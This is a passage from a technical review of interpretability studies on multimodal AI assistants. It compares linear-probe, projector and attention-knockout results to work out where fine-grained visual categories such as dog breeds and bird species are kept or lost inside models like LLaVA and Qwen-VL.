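A larger language model helped only partly. LLaVA-NeXT's text answers on dog breeds improved from 31.0% with 7 billion weights to 49.4% with 34 billion, and the probe on its output improved from 37.5% to 51.3%. The output probe was still 35.6 points below the probe on the same model's projector. With 13 billion weights, the answers improved to 36.9%, but the output probe did not improve (37.0%). On Pascal VOC, the largest model's answers and output probe both reached 97.0%, slightly above its projector probe.

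In the control with shuffled labels, the probe on LLaVA-NeXT's output oddly scored 15.5% on Pascal VOC, more than twice the rate of guessing, and the researchers do not explain why. But this control only guards against scores that are too high, so it can't explain a surprisingly low one. The same procedure's result on coarse-grained categories is a more relevant check. The probe on LLaVA-1.5's output reached 91.1% on Pascal VOC, so the drop on dog breeds cannot come from a procedure that always fails at that stage.

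### What could explain the conflict?

Although their conclusions differ, both studies found that the encoder separates fine-grained categories well and that LLaVA-1.5 names them badly. When Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 20 names to choose from, it correctly named 29.6% of the flowers and 22.0% of the cars. When Chandhok and colleagues gave it 15 names, it correctly named 19.9% of the dogs and 34.6% of the birds. The studies contradict each other only on what a probe can read from the language model's output. Chandhok and colleagues mention the earlier study's finding that LLaVA's answers and probes fall short of CLIP, but they do not discuss why the earlier probes did so much better than their own.

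**The number of categories** makes the conflict worse. Choosing among 15 breeds is much easier than choosing among 196 cars or 1,000 ImageNet categories. To put the results on one scale, Fano's inequality converts an error rate e into a minimum amount of information about the category C in a hidden state h. For K equally common categories, it gives

I(C; h) ≥ log₂ K − H(e) − e · log₂(K − 1)

where H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the probe is right on a given image. The ImageNet probe on LLaVA's last layer shows that the averaged vector holds at least 6.9 of the 10 bits that identify a category. The probe for cars shows at least 5.6 of 7.6 bits. Identifying one of 15 dog breeds takes only 3.9 bits. The probe on the projector's output proves that 3.0 of them are present, and the probe on the language model's output proves only 0.3.

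These are minimums, however, so the low score on dogs does not count against the high score on cars.

The number of training images does not explain the conflict either. Chandhok and colleagues trained on 1,500 photographs of dogs (100 per breed) and 500 of birds (about 33 per species). Zhang and colleagues had plenty of images for ImageNet but only about 41 per category for cars and about 20 for flowers, and their flower probe still reached 96.2%. Chandhok and colleagues also trained a probe on the projector's output, using the same 1,500 dog photographs and vectors of the same length, and it reached 88.7%.

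The probe's training is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues give the optimizer, learning rate and number of passes, while Chandhok and colleagues say only that their probe is a single-layer logistic regression. If some dimensions of the last layer are much larger than others and are not standardised, a probe can take a long time to learn small differences. Dog breeds differ less than dogs and buses do, so this could affect Stanford Dogs much more than Pascal VOC.

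The language model probably does not discard dog breeds while keeping flowers and cars. ImageNet offers a partial test, because Stanford Dogs took its photographs of 120 breeds from there, but Zhang and colleagues do not report their ImageNet probe's accuracy by breed. If the probe had been right for only 25.9% of the images of these breeds, it would have needed about 84% on the other 880 categories to reach its average of 77.1%. That is almost as high as the encoder's average, so nearly all of the loss would have to be in the dogs, which seems unlikely given how much LLaVA lost on cars. Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between the probe's accuracy on a category and the frequency of its name in LLaVA's training data, so rare names, which include many dog breeds, were no harder for the probe than common ones.

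The questions also differed. Zhang and colleagues listed no options, while Chandhok and colleagues listed 15 and asked for one word. The wording can't change the hidden states of the visual tokens, which come before the question, but it can change the hidden state at the last position. With an open question, LLaVA is often about to write "The", and that state may still contain information about several possible names. If the model has to begin with a name, the name it has chosen could dominate the last layer more. Neither study trained the same probe with both questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

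The choice of positions is the most plausible explanation. In the main text, Chandhok and colleagues write that they averaged the output over T tokens, without specifying which ones. In the appendix, they write that they trained the probe on the "output response tokens", which suggests the tokens of the assistant's answer. If so, they measured something very different from what Zhang and colleagues measured. Once the assistant has written "beagle", the word becomes part of the input at the next step, so a probe on that state can easily detect which breed the model chose. The last layer is then predicting what follows the word, usually the end of the answer, and the details of the photograph are of little use for that. Such a probe would mostly recover the assistant's answer, even when it is wrong.

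The results fit this reading. Chandhok and colleagues compare the accuracy of a probe on the language model's output with that of the text answer, in 14 comparisons on recognition tasks across all sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The two never differ by more than seven points, whether the accuracy is 20% or 97%. Zhang and colleagues found a difference of 54 points on ImageNet. The BLIP models' probes often did much better than their answers, but Chandhok and colleagues note that these models write continuous text even when asked for one word, so their answers may lose points that a probe on the same text would not.

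The probe on the output also missed information that the model used. On PaintSkills, LLaVA-1.5's text answers were right for 97.0% of the images and the probe for 94.4%. For LLaVA-NeXT, the figures were 97.7% and 94.2%. The model computes its answers from its hidden states, so those states must have contained the information behind its correct answers. Either the averaging removed some of that information or the probe didn't learn to read it. Because the probe can miss information about easy categories, it gives only weak evidence that the information about dog breeds is gone.

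The BLIP models' results are also too erratic to be explained simply by the language model losing the category. At the last layer, BLIP-2's probe was right for 58.1% of the dogs and 20.5% of the birds, and InstructBLIP's for 28.5% of the dogs and 60.7% of the birds. At the projector's output, all four scores were between 92% and 94%. An inability to carry fine distinctions would not obviously explain why InstructBLIP's additional training made the score for dogs much worse and the score for birds much better. Such swings are more likely if the probe's accuracy depends on what the models happened to write.

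The choice of positions can thus decide the outcome, and other studies state theirs more clearly. *Line of Sight* (2025) averages only the image positions of LLaVA-NeXT. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) trains probes for dog breeds on the last position of the prompt at every layer, then keeps the probes fixed while changing the wording of the question. The last position is better for testing whether the assistant could have started its answer with the right name, while the image positions are better for testing whether the language model has kept what it received from the projector.

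### Evidence from other assistants

In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) made a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a more recent assistant from Alibaba. They averaged the visual tokens after the encoder, after the projector and after the last layer of the language model, and trained a separate linear classifier for each level of the biological taxonomy, such as family, genus and species. They used all 200 bird species in CUB, the dataset from which Chandhok and colleagues had taken 15, and 4,271 plant species from the iNaturalist dataset.

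The probes did about equally well at all three stages. They also did better than the assistant itself, although the assistant only had to choose among four options. It picked the right species for 65.5% of the birds and 41.6% of the plants. Tan and colleagues made the options difficult by using another image-text model to select the three wrong names that best matched each image.

This is good evidence against the idea that language models generally destroy fine-grained information about images. It doesn't settle the question for LLaVA-1.5, which is older and was trained differently. The evidence also concerns the visual tokens, whose states in the last layer do not affect the answer. Like Chandhok and colleagues, Tan and colleagues attribute the poor answers to the language model, but they argue that it lacks knowledge of the taxonomy, not that it loses the visual information.

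Their design would miss a loss of readability in the middle of the language model. In *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed the averaged visual tokens at every layer of several assistants, using CUB and 100 ImageNet categories. For all the models and both datasets, accuracy was lower in the middle layers than at the language model's input. They describe this as a sacrifice of visual detail to produce text. In support, they show that the probe's accuracy declined during training while the model's answers to questions about images improved.

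But a low score in the middle layers may not mean that the information is lost. The drop was largest there, so the probes did better again in later layers. Since information about the photograph can only shrink from layer to layer, whatever a probe reads from the visual tokens in a later layer must have been present in the middle layers too. It was either in a form that a linear probe could not read or in differences between tokens that averaging removed.

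*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) gives an example of the same effect between the encoder and the language model. In the assistant mPLUG-Owl, linear probes recognized objects in greyscale images poorly from the encoder's output, but much better after the component that connects the encoder to the language model. The researchers therefore interpret the low score as a sign that the object information was less accessible, and note that a nonlinear probe might have found more.

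Wang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the visual tokens and found that in the deepest layers their hidden states come closest to uninformative tokens such as "in", a full stop or a line break. They suggest that the model learns to mute the visual tokens there, because predicting the next word makes little sense for a patch of an image. The probes on Qwen2.5-VL could still identify bird and plant species from the visual tokens after the last layer, so the logit lens result alone does not show that the category has vanished.

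## What does the projector keep, and what does it lose?

Chandhok and colleagues' probes were at most five points less accurate on the projector's output than on the vision encoder's, so the projector seems to pass on nearly everything a classifier needs. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compared the vectors before and after the projector in other ways and concluded that it substantially distorts them. Both findings can be true, because a projector can rearrange vectors without destroying the information in them.

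### What each design can discard

The simplest projector is a single linear layer, which computes y = Mx + a from each patch vector x. The layer loses information only if M maps some direction to zero. Two patches that differ only along that direction then become identical, and no later part of the model can separate them. Otherwise, anyone who knows M and a can compute x from y.

In LLaVA-1.5's projector, the GELU function can erase differences between strongly negative numbers. But the first matrix expands each vector to four times as many numbers, so a difference lost in some of them will usually survive in others.

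Other projectors also reduce the number of vectors, which saves computation. *DeCo* (2024) calls them compressive. Qwen2.5-VL joins four neighbouring patch vectors and uses a two-layer network to turn them into one visual token. BLIP-2's Q-Former and the similar resampler in Idefics2, an assistant from Hugging Face, start from a small set of query vectors that are the same for every image. Each query uses attention to collect a weighted mix of the patch vectors, and the resulting vectors replace the patch vectors. Training determines what the queries collect, so they may miss details that captions seldom mention, such as a bird's wing bars.

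Li and colleagues list the sizes for three assistants:

| Assistant | Encoder output | Projector output | Numbers per image, after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 0.7 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 0.4 |

These ratios are a poor guide to whether the projector keeps the category. Neighbouring patches repeat much of the same information, so a compressor can discard many numbers and still keep the species. A projector with ample capacity may also use little of it.

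Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, used von Neumann entropy to measure how evenly the vectors of 100 photographs spread over different directions. The entropy was 4.84 before the projector, 2.48 after a trained linear projector and 2.04 after a trained two-layer projector. Untrained projectors left it at about 4.82. If the logarithms are natural, the fall from 4.84 to 2.04 corresponds to going from 126 equally used directions to eight.

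Jiang and colleagues conclude that the projector removes redundant information, but the entropy they measure falls whenever a projector shrinks some directions relative to others, even if every difference remains recoverable. Their formula also doesn't subtract the average vector, so adding a large offset to every patch would lower the entropy without removing any information.

### Neighbours and reconstructions

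Li and colleagues measured what the projector loses in two ways, using versions of LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL with seven or eight billion weights. One measure, neighbour overlap, is the share of an image's k most similar images in the dataset that stay the same after the projector. To compute it, they average each image's vectors into one and find its neighbours before and after the projector. If two of three neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 0.67.

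They computed the neighbour overlap for k = 10, 50 and 100 on images from three question-answering datasets: SEED-Bench, VQAv2 and VizWiz, whose photographs come from blind and low-vision people. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept around half of the neighbours, and the highest overlap was 61.6%, for LLaVA with k = 100. Qwen2.5-VL kept only about a tenth.

To find out whether this reshuffling hurts, they turned to the bird photographs in CUB and checked how often an image's nearest neighbours showed the same species:

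| Assistant | Neighbour overlap (%) | Same species nearest, before → after (%) | Same species among nearest five, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40 | 8.3 → 6.2 | 21.8 → 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 39 | 13.1 → 10.9 | 30.8 → 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 4.2 → 10.7 | 11.7 → 26.4 |

For the five nearest neighbours, LLaVA's rate fell by about a fifth. The paper's text gives a fall of 41.4%, but that number matches the result for the single nearest neighbour under a different similarity measure. Qwen2.5-VL's neighbours changed the most, and its rate more than doubled. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Alibaba continued to train Qwen2.5-VL's encoder with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed fixed.

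The other measure is the reconstruction loss. For each assistant, the researchers trained a network on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, to predict the encoder's patch vectors from the projector's output, and measured the squared error for each patch. Because they standardised the vectors, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The average loss on COCO test images was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

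The comparison between assistants is unreliable. Qwen2.5-VL's loss was 1.069 on all five datasets where Li and colleagues measured it, which suggests that the reconstruction network had learned nothing about individual images. The projector must have kept some information, since its output was better than its input at finding birds of the same species. The type of reconstruction network also affects the loss. A small multilayer network reconstructing from LLaVA's vectors had losses of 0.050 to 0.056, while a larger transformer's were 0.228 to 0.237. Li and colleagues had to use transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL because those assistants' projectors change the number of vectors. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether a high loss means the projector lost information or the reconstruction network failed to learn.

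Comparisons within one assistant are more informative. Li and colleagues scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. On COCO, LLaVA scored 74.0 on the quarter of images with the highest loss and 87.0 on the quarter with the lowest. For Idefics2, the scores were 40.8 and 66.1. Across individual images, the relationship was weak for LLaVA (rank correlation −0.08) and Idefics2 (−0.21), and absent for Qwen2.5-VL.

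The most specific evidence comes from VizWiz, which marks the region of each photograph that contains the answer. LLaVA's answers were less accurate when the loss was higher in that region's patches, but more accurate when it was higher elsewhere. For Idefics2, higher loss anywhere was associated with worse answers, and for Qwen2.5-VL there was again no clear relationship. In one example, LLaVA answered "18" to the question "What is the fifth number?" The correct answer was 8, and patches showing it were among the ten with the highest loss in the image.

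The example does not show that the projector lost the digit and thereby caused the error. Blurred or unusual patches could be both hard to reconstruct and hard to read, even if the projector kept everything the encoder supplied. Li and colleagues did not repair the patches to see whether the answer changed. The example is also about reading a number, whereas identifying a species may depend on details spread over many patches.

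### Same information, different neighbours

A photograph's nearest neighbours can change while a classifier does equally well. For example, suppose the encoder describes each photograph with two numbers, one that depends on the animal and one on the background. The projector divides the animal number by three and doubles the background number.

| Photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea pig on straw | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
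| Guinea pig on carpet | (3, 2) | (1, 4) |
| Hamster on straw | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hamster on carpet | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |

Before the projector, the guinea pig on straw is at distance 2 from the other guinea pig and 3 from the hamster on straw. After the projector, these distances are 4 and 1, so its nearest neighbour is now the hamster. The nearest neighbour changes in the same way for all four photographs, so the neighbour overlap for k = 1 is zero.

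A linear classifier doesn't suffer at all. Before the projector, it can compute the animal number minus 1.5 and answer "guinea pig" if the result is positive. After the projector, it can compute three times the animal number minus 1.5, which gives exactly the same scores. This works for any invertible matrix M, because

Wh + b = (WM⁻¹)(Mh) + b

For every linear probe on h there is a linear probe on Mh that makes the same predictions, and vice versa, so the best possible accuracy is the same.

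The opposite can also happen. Suppose a projector receives the vectors in the "after" column and sets the animal number to zero. Each guinea pig now has the same vector as the hamster with the same background. Every photograph keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is perfect, but no classifier can tell the animals apart.

Other geometric measures have the same weakness. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the visual tokens of 13 assistants with random noise. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 38 to 50 points, but four standard measures of similarity between visual and text hidden states did not reliably distinguish the noise from real images.

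Qwen2.5-VL behaves much like the guinea pig example. On CUB, its projector kept only 8% of the neighbours, yet probes in the study by Tan and colleagues identified the bird species about equally well before and after the projector. This also helps explain another result from Li and colleagues, who looked for the rotation that best maps the averaged vectors after the projector back onto those before it. The error was much larger for LLaVA (16.62) than for Idefics2 (4.93) or Qwen2.5-VL (4.41), even though LLaVA's patches were by far the easiest to reconstruct. A rotation cannot undo stretching, so the error can be large even when the projector loses very little.

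The formula does not fully apply to real probes and projectors. In the example, the weight on the animal number must triple, which makes its squared-weight penalty nine times as large. Probes with such a penalty, like the ones that *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trains on 50 images per ImageNet class, can therefore score differently after an invertible map. Standardising the numbers first would solve the problem in the example, but not if the projector stretched a diagonal direction. LLaVA's projector also isn't linear, so the average of the projected patches is not the projection of their average. That alone can raise or lower the score of a probe on averaged vectors by a few points.

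### Finding the category without a fitted classifier

A probe learns from its training labels to triple the weight on the animal number. The language model receives a photograph without such labels, and its weights are already fixed. In the example, the difference between the animals makes up 69% of the variance before the projector and 6% after it, so a model that responds mainly to the largest differences would mostly respond to the carpet.

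Angles also matter because, as Gröger and colleagues point out, the language models they studied normalise vectors before computing attention scores, so the scores depend on a token's direction, not its length. The two animals on carpet are 56 degrees apart before the projector but only 14 degrees apart after it. The model can still separate them, but it needs weights that amplify this small difference, which it will have learned only if its training rewarded the distinction.

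LLaVA's first training stage, which trains only the projector, probably does little to teach such distinctions. Gröger and colleagues replaced it with a formula that uses no captions. The formula takes the directions in which the encoder's vectors vary most, matches them in order with the corresponding directions of the language model's word vectors, and rescales each one to the same spread. After the usual second stage, LLaVA's combination of encoder and language model reached 98.8% of the standard version's average score across 16 benchmarks.

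By default, the formula keeps only 512 of the 1,024 directions in CLIP's patch vectors. With a smaller language model, even 64 directions were enough to beat the standard training. The second stage can still change the projector, so the discarded directions may return. But if the features that separate similar species vary little across ordinary images, general benchmarks would be unlikely to show that they were missing.

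Jiang and colleagues tested whether the language model could recognise objects at its input, without fitting a classifier. They compared each visual token with the language model's own vector for an object's name, selected the tokens that matched best, and measured how well they covered the object. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, an untrained projector scored 0.065, while LLaVA's projector scored 0.142 after the first training stage and 0.152 after the second. The vector for an object's name is therefore a poor guide to which tokens show the object, at least before the language model has processed them. Later layers may still connect the tokens to the name, as the logit lens examples suggest.

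### Assistants with several entry points

In LLaVA, the projector's output enters the language model once and carries all the information the model receives about an image. Newer designs often supply visual information more than once. *DeepStack* (2024) introduced an assistant that adds more visual tokens at deeper layers of the language model, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant that takes them from intermediate layers of the vision encoder. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) explains that Qwen3-VL has four projectors. One supplies the visual tokens at the input, and the outputs of the other three are added to the hidden states after the first three layers.

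A probe on the input tokens of Qwen3-VL misses part of what the language model receives. If probe accuracy rises between the input and the third layer, the category may have become easier to read, or new information may have arrived. The data-processing inequality applies only to all four sets of tokens together.

How much a probe misses depends on the model. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, gave the edited version to only some of the entry points, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, the edit changed 80 of 128 answers when only the deeper entries received it, and 6 when only the input did. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it changed 81 of 124 answers when only the input received it, and none when only the deeper entries did. Setting the deeper entries to zero also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on questions about objects' attributes by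 only 0.3 points.

The deeper entries can matter more when the input is poor. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B images of striped shapes in which only the deeper entries showed a different stripe direction. These entries changed 20% of the answers when the input was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. The same could happen with a small or blurred bird, but the experiments did not cover species. A researcher who probes Qwen3-VL for species should include all four sets of tokens.

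## At which layers can the category be read, and when does it reach the answer position?

In the same layer, a probe for the category can score very differently at the visual tokens than at the last position of the prompt, where the assistant starts its answer. Researchers have therefore also tried to find the layers where visual information moves from the visual tokens to that last position.

### What the image positions contain

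Categories can be read at the image positions even before the first layer of the language model. Wang, Wang and Ding trained probes on the averaged projector output of 13 assistants to sort images into 20 categories. The probes classified 74.4% to 78.5% of the images correctly, compared with about 5% for guessing.

The category names appear later. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of photographs with labelled objects, and the exact categories emerged gradually from the middle layers to the deep ones. This is consistent with the probe results, because probes don't depend on the unembedding matrix as the logit lens does.

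The logit lens may also underestimate how much can be read from the early layers. *LatentLens* (2026) compares visual tokens with the hidden states of ordinary text at every layer, instead of with the unembedding matrix. Even at the input, the visual tokens tended to be most similar to text states from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, and they changed very little as they passed through the language model. They may therefore enter the model already resembling half-processed text, which the unembedding matrix decodes poorly.

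*Process then Retrieve* (2026) copied the visual tokens' hidden states from an early layer of the assistant PaliGemma-3B straight into its final layers. This shifted the next-token distribution by only 0.01, compared with 11.36 when the same was done with text tokens. The paper concludes that visual tokens need no further processing once they leave the projector. But the output would also stay the same if the final layers took no information from the visual tokens.

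Some evidence suggests that late layers take very little from the visual tokens. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced what the language model computed for these tokens with averages over 100 examples. Accuracy often held up when the replacement covered only early or only late layers, but fell much further when it reached the intermediate ones. The 10-billion-weight version of PaliGemma better supports the "no further processing" view. Copying its early visual states into later layers raised the score the researchers tracked by about 3.5, so those later layers must have read the visual tokens and been able to use the early states. Both studies measured the models' outputs, not how well a probe could read a category.

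### Dog breeds at the last position

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Zhuoran Yu and Yong Jae Lee followed a fine-grained category through every layer at the last position. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B, and a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3 8B.

Yu and Lee paired every photograph of the ImageNet dog breeds with the same "anchor" question, "Does this image show an animal?", and told the model to reply only with yes or no. They discarded photographs for which the model did not answer "yes". Then they trained a separate linear probe for each layer to predict the breed from the hidden state at the last position. Because the question was the same for all breeds, the probes could not learn the breed from the text.

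They froze these probes and tested them on other photographs of the same breeds, changing the question in one of three ways:

- New wording, such as "picture" for "image" or "feature" for "show". The right answer is still "yes".
- A new concept, "plane" for "animal", which changes the right answer to "no".
- A new answer format, 1 or 0 for yes or no.

The analysis includes only the photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both versions of the question. If a probe's accuracy at a given layer falls when the question changes, the hidden state in that layer must depend on whatever changed. The table shows the layers in which each pattern appeared.

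| Pattern | LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers) | LLaVA-NeXT (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording has little effect | 1–4 | early layers | 1 |
| New wording lowers accuracy | 5–13 | middle layers | 2–10 |
| Accuracy is rising or high with the 1/0 format | 12–15 | 10–15 | 10–20 |
| New wording has little effect again, but "plane" still lowers accuracy | after about 14 | late layers | 21–28 |

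The paper plots accuracy as curves and gives a number for only one of the drops. In layer 13 of LLaVA-1.5, replacing "show" with "feature" lowered the probe's accuracy by about 40%.

Yu and Lee interpret the patterns as four stages. In LLaVA-1.5, layers 1 to 4 bring visual information to the last position, layers 5 to 11 combine it with the wording of the question, layers 12 to 15 decide the answer, and the remaining layers prepare its form. (Elsewhere they extend the second stage to layer 13.) They separate the last two stages based on evidence from the 1/0 format. The model must make the same decision in both formats, so the probe should work well while the model decides and worse once it prepares a different token.

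These ranges show where the hidden state depends on the question, which is not the same as where the breed is readable. Suppose the new wording moves every hidden state h by the same vector d. The probe's scores become

W(h + d) + b = (Wh + b) + Wd

The term Wd adds a fixed amount to each breed's score, whatever the photograph shows. If it adds five points to "beagle" and nothing to the others, the probe will call most dogs beagles, and its accuracy will drop sharply. A probe with the offsets b − Wd would be exactly as accurate as the old one was before the change. The breed could therefore be just as readable in layer 13 under the new wording, but only a probe trained on that wording would show it. The same applies to the late layers, where "plane" kept accuracy low. All the probes were trained on photographs for which the model was about to answer "yes", and a state that leads to "no" may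 lie elsewhere.

The models could also have answered the anchor question by recognizing an animal, without identifying its breed, yet the probes still found breed information at the last position. A question about the breed might bring more of that information there, or bring it in different layers. Yu and Lee never asked the models to name the breed, so their probe results can't be compared with the models' answers.

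LLaVA-NeXT behaves much like LLaVA-1.5, although it has four times as many visual tokens, more numerous and varied instruction examples and a language model trained on different text. These factors therefore seem to matter little. Yu and Lee attribute Qwen2-VL's longer third stage to its language model's architecture. That is possible, but Qwen2-VL also differs from both LLaVA models in its tokenizer, training text and image processing, and results from a single model aren't enough to separate these causes.

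In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of Lingshu, a family of medical assistants, on both the averaged image tokens and the last position. The categories came from medical images, such as normal, benign and malignant breast ultrasounds. Probes on the last position typically scored lower in the early layers and caught up in the middle to deep layers, as one would expect if attention gradually carries the category to that position.

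Zhu and colleagues call the two scores "comprehension" and "utilization". The second name overstates the result, because a probe on the last position can show that the category reached that position but not that the model used it. They also write that the averaged image tokens set an upper bound for the last position. The data-processing inequality guarantees this only for the full set of image tokens, since attention can pick out the few tokens that show a lesion, which averaging would mostly dilute. Their probes were small two-layer networks, so a high score at the last position also doesn't mean that a linear step could have read the category.

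### Blocking attention between the image and the answer

Probes find information at a position, but they can't show which layers carried it there. For that, researchers block attention between chosen positions and measure the damage, a method called attention knockout. In each layer, position i gives position j the weight

a_ij = exp(s_ij + m_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik + m_ik)

where s_ij is a score that depends on the two hidden states. The number m_ij is normally 0 for earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, which is why a visual token cannot attend to the question after it. To cut the question off from the image, a researcher also sets m_ij to minus infinity for every question position i and image position j. Their weights become 0, and the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again.

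*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to four LLaVA models. The researchers used six types of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, and kept only those the model had answered correctly. They measured the relative change in the probability of the answer, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.36 counts as −60%. Each test blocked nine neighbouring layers. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

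| Blocked connection | Centre of the blocked layers | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question from image | about 0–4 | about −60% on average |
| Question from image | about 10 | about −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Last position from question | middle layers | up to about −30% |
| Last position from image | any | close to zero for most question types |

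For these questions, most of the visual information moves from the image to the words of the question in the lower layers, and from there to the last position in the middle layers. Further tests blocked the patches showing the object in question separately from the rest of the image. Blocking the rest of the image did the most damage in the lowest layers, while blocking the object did the most damage around layer 10. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues conclude that the model first gathers a general impression of the image and then details about the relevant object.

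They also applied the logit lens to the last position. In the middle layers, the probability of the lowercase form of the right answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. In later layers, it fell as the probability of the capitalized form rose. The model had thus selected the word around the middle of the network, and later layers determined its capitalization, which fits Yu and Lee's last two stages.

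Each test covers nine layers, so the locations are approximate. The effect at "layer 4" comes from blocking everything up to layer 8. A more important limitation for species and breeds is that only one of the six question types is about categories, and it offers two very different options, as in "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?" The other five are about attributes, positions, comparisons and whether objects are present. The results are good evidence of how LLaVA answers questions in general, but weaker evidence of how it would tell one warbler from another.

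*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) studied longer answers. It asked InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, and LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe about 80 everyday photographs, and blocked attention while the models wrote. GPT-4 then listed the objects in the original description and in the one written with attention blocked. The two lists were compared using F1, which combines the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original with the share of original objects that remained. Inconsistencies in GPT-4's lists limited the score to about 0.8 even when blocking had no effect.

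When the words of the answer could not attend to the image in any layer, InternVL2 still reached an F1 of 0.4, relying on what the words "describe the image" had absorbed. It could still mention a cat in a sink, for example, but no longer mentioned the faucet and the toothpaste. When the words of the instruction could not attend to the image, the score was zero. The model typically apologized and said it couldn't see images, even though the answer's own words still had access to the image. It may have scored zero because it took the prompt to contain no image, not because all visual information has to pass through the instruction.

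Allowing attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40 gave scores of 0.75 to 0.81, about as good as with no blocking. Blocking it after layer 40 made almost no difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important layers were 4 to 20 of 32.

In LLaVA's short answers, the last position took almost nothing directly from the image, whereas InternVL2's descriptions depended on direct access to the image for small details. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. "Which piece of furniture is striated?" specifies what to look for, so the question positions can collect it, but with "Describe the image" the model has to go back to the image for each detail as it writes. A question like "What type of object is in this photo?" lies in between, and its positions might not collect small details such as a wing bar or the shape of an ear. But GPT-4 compared objects and ignored their attributes, so the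 experiment can't show which route fine distinctions take.

Other experiments suggest that the route visual information takes depends on what is available. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave assistants an image of pure noise and inserted the text tokens' hidden states from a run with the real image. The models could still recover the right answer, although they normally used the text tokens only as a secondary source. *From Vision to Language* (2026) blocked attention in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on questions with two written options, and found that visual information entered mainly at the words in the options that named visible things. If this holds for species, a list of class names in the prompt gives information about the category more positions where it can gather, and a researcher who adds a list may have to probe those positions too.

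### Information that arrives too late

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested assistants on two-step questions. For example, to name the country where a photographed glacier lies, an assistant has to recognize the Perito Moreno Glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. They counted only images whose main subject the assistant had identified correctly. On these, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, while Llama-2-7B-chat, a close relative of its language model, answered 30% correctly when given the name as text. Gemma-3-12B, which Google trained on images and text from the beginning, scored 40% with either the image or the name.

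To find out when the models recognize an image's subject, Venhoff and colleagues trained linear probes for 50 ImageNet categories on the averaged hidden states of the question. In three LLaVA-style models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. The researchers argue that this timing matters because language models look up facts about a named thing in their early layers. If LLaVA recognizes the subject only after those layers, it misses the lookup.

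Some of the probes' early-layer accuracy in Gemma and Qwen could come from the questions rather than the photographs. GPT-4.1 wrote each photograph's question after being told the category, so the wording can contain hints. For example, a question about who first bred something rules out volcanoes. Hints alone probably don't explain the result, since the same kind of question did not help the early layers of the LLaVA models. Probing the questions without the photographs would show how much the text contributes.

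An intervention supports the timing argument more directly. For each of the three LLaVA-style models, the researchers took 100 questions that the assistant had got wrong and its text-only counterpart had got right. They copied what the text-only model's early layers had computed for the name into the assistant. This recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted it at random positions, so nearly half of the recovery did not depend on the position.

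A simpler test for lateness is to copy the visual tokens' own late states back into earlier layers, so that the model processes them again. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), this raised accuracy on a range of visual tasks by 4.6 points on average and closed about a third of the gap to text versions of the same tasks. In the study by Venhoff and colleagues, it recovered only 13%, less than the random insertions. So late visual states sometimes contain something the model could have used earlier, but the benefit varies with the task.

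All these interventions concern facts and general tasks. An assistant that has to name a bird's species needs the name only at the end of the network, so it can recognize the bird later than an assistant that has to say where the bird migrates. Recognition still can't come arbitrarily late, because the visual tokens can affect the answer only through attention from later token positions, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B that attention matters mostly between layers 4 and 20.

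If a probe on LLaVA's averaged visual tokens identifies 50% of species at layer 10 and 90% at layer 28, the 90% is a poor guide to what the assistant could have named, because hardly anything the model writes still depends on those tokens by layer 28. The later layers can only make existing information easier to read, and here they did so too late for the other positions to use it. A score of 90% at the last position in layer 20 would be much stronger evidence that the assistant could have given the name.

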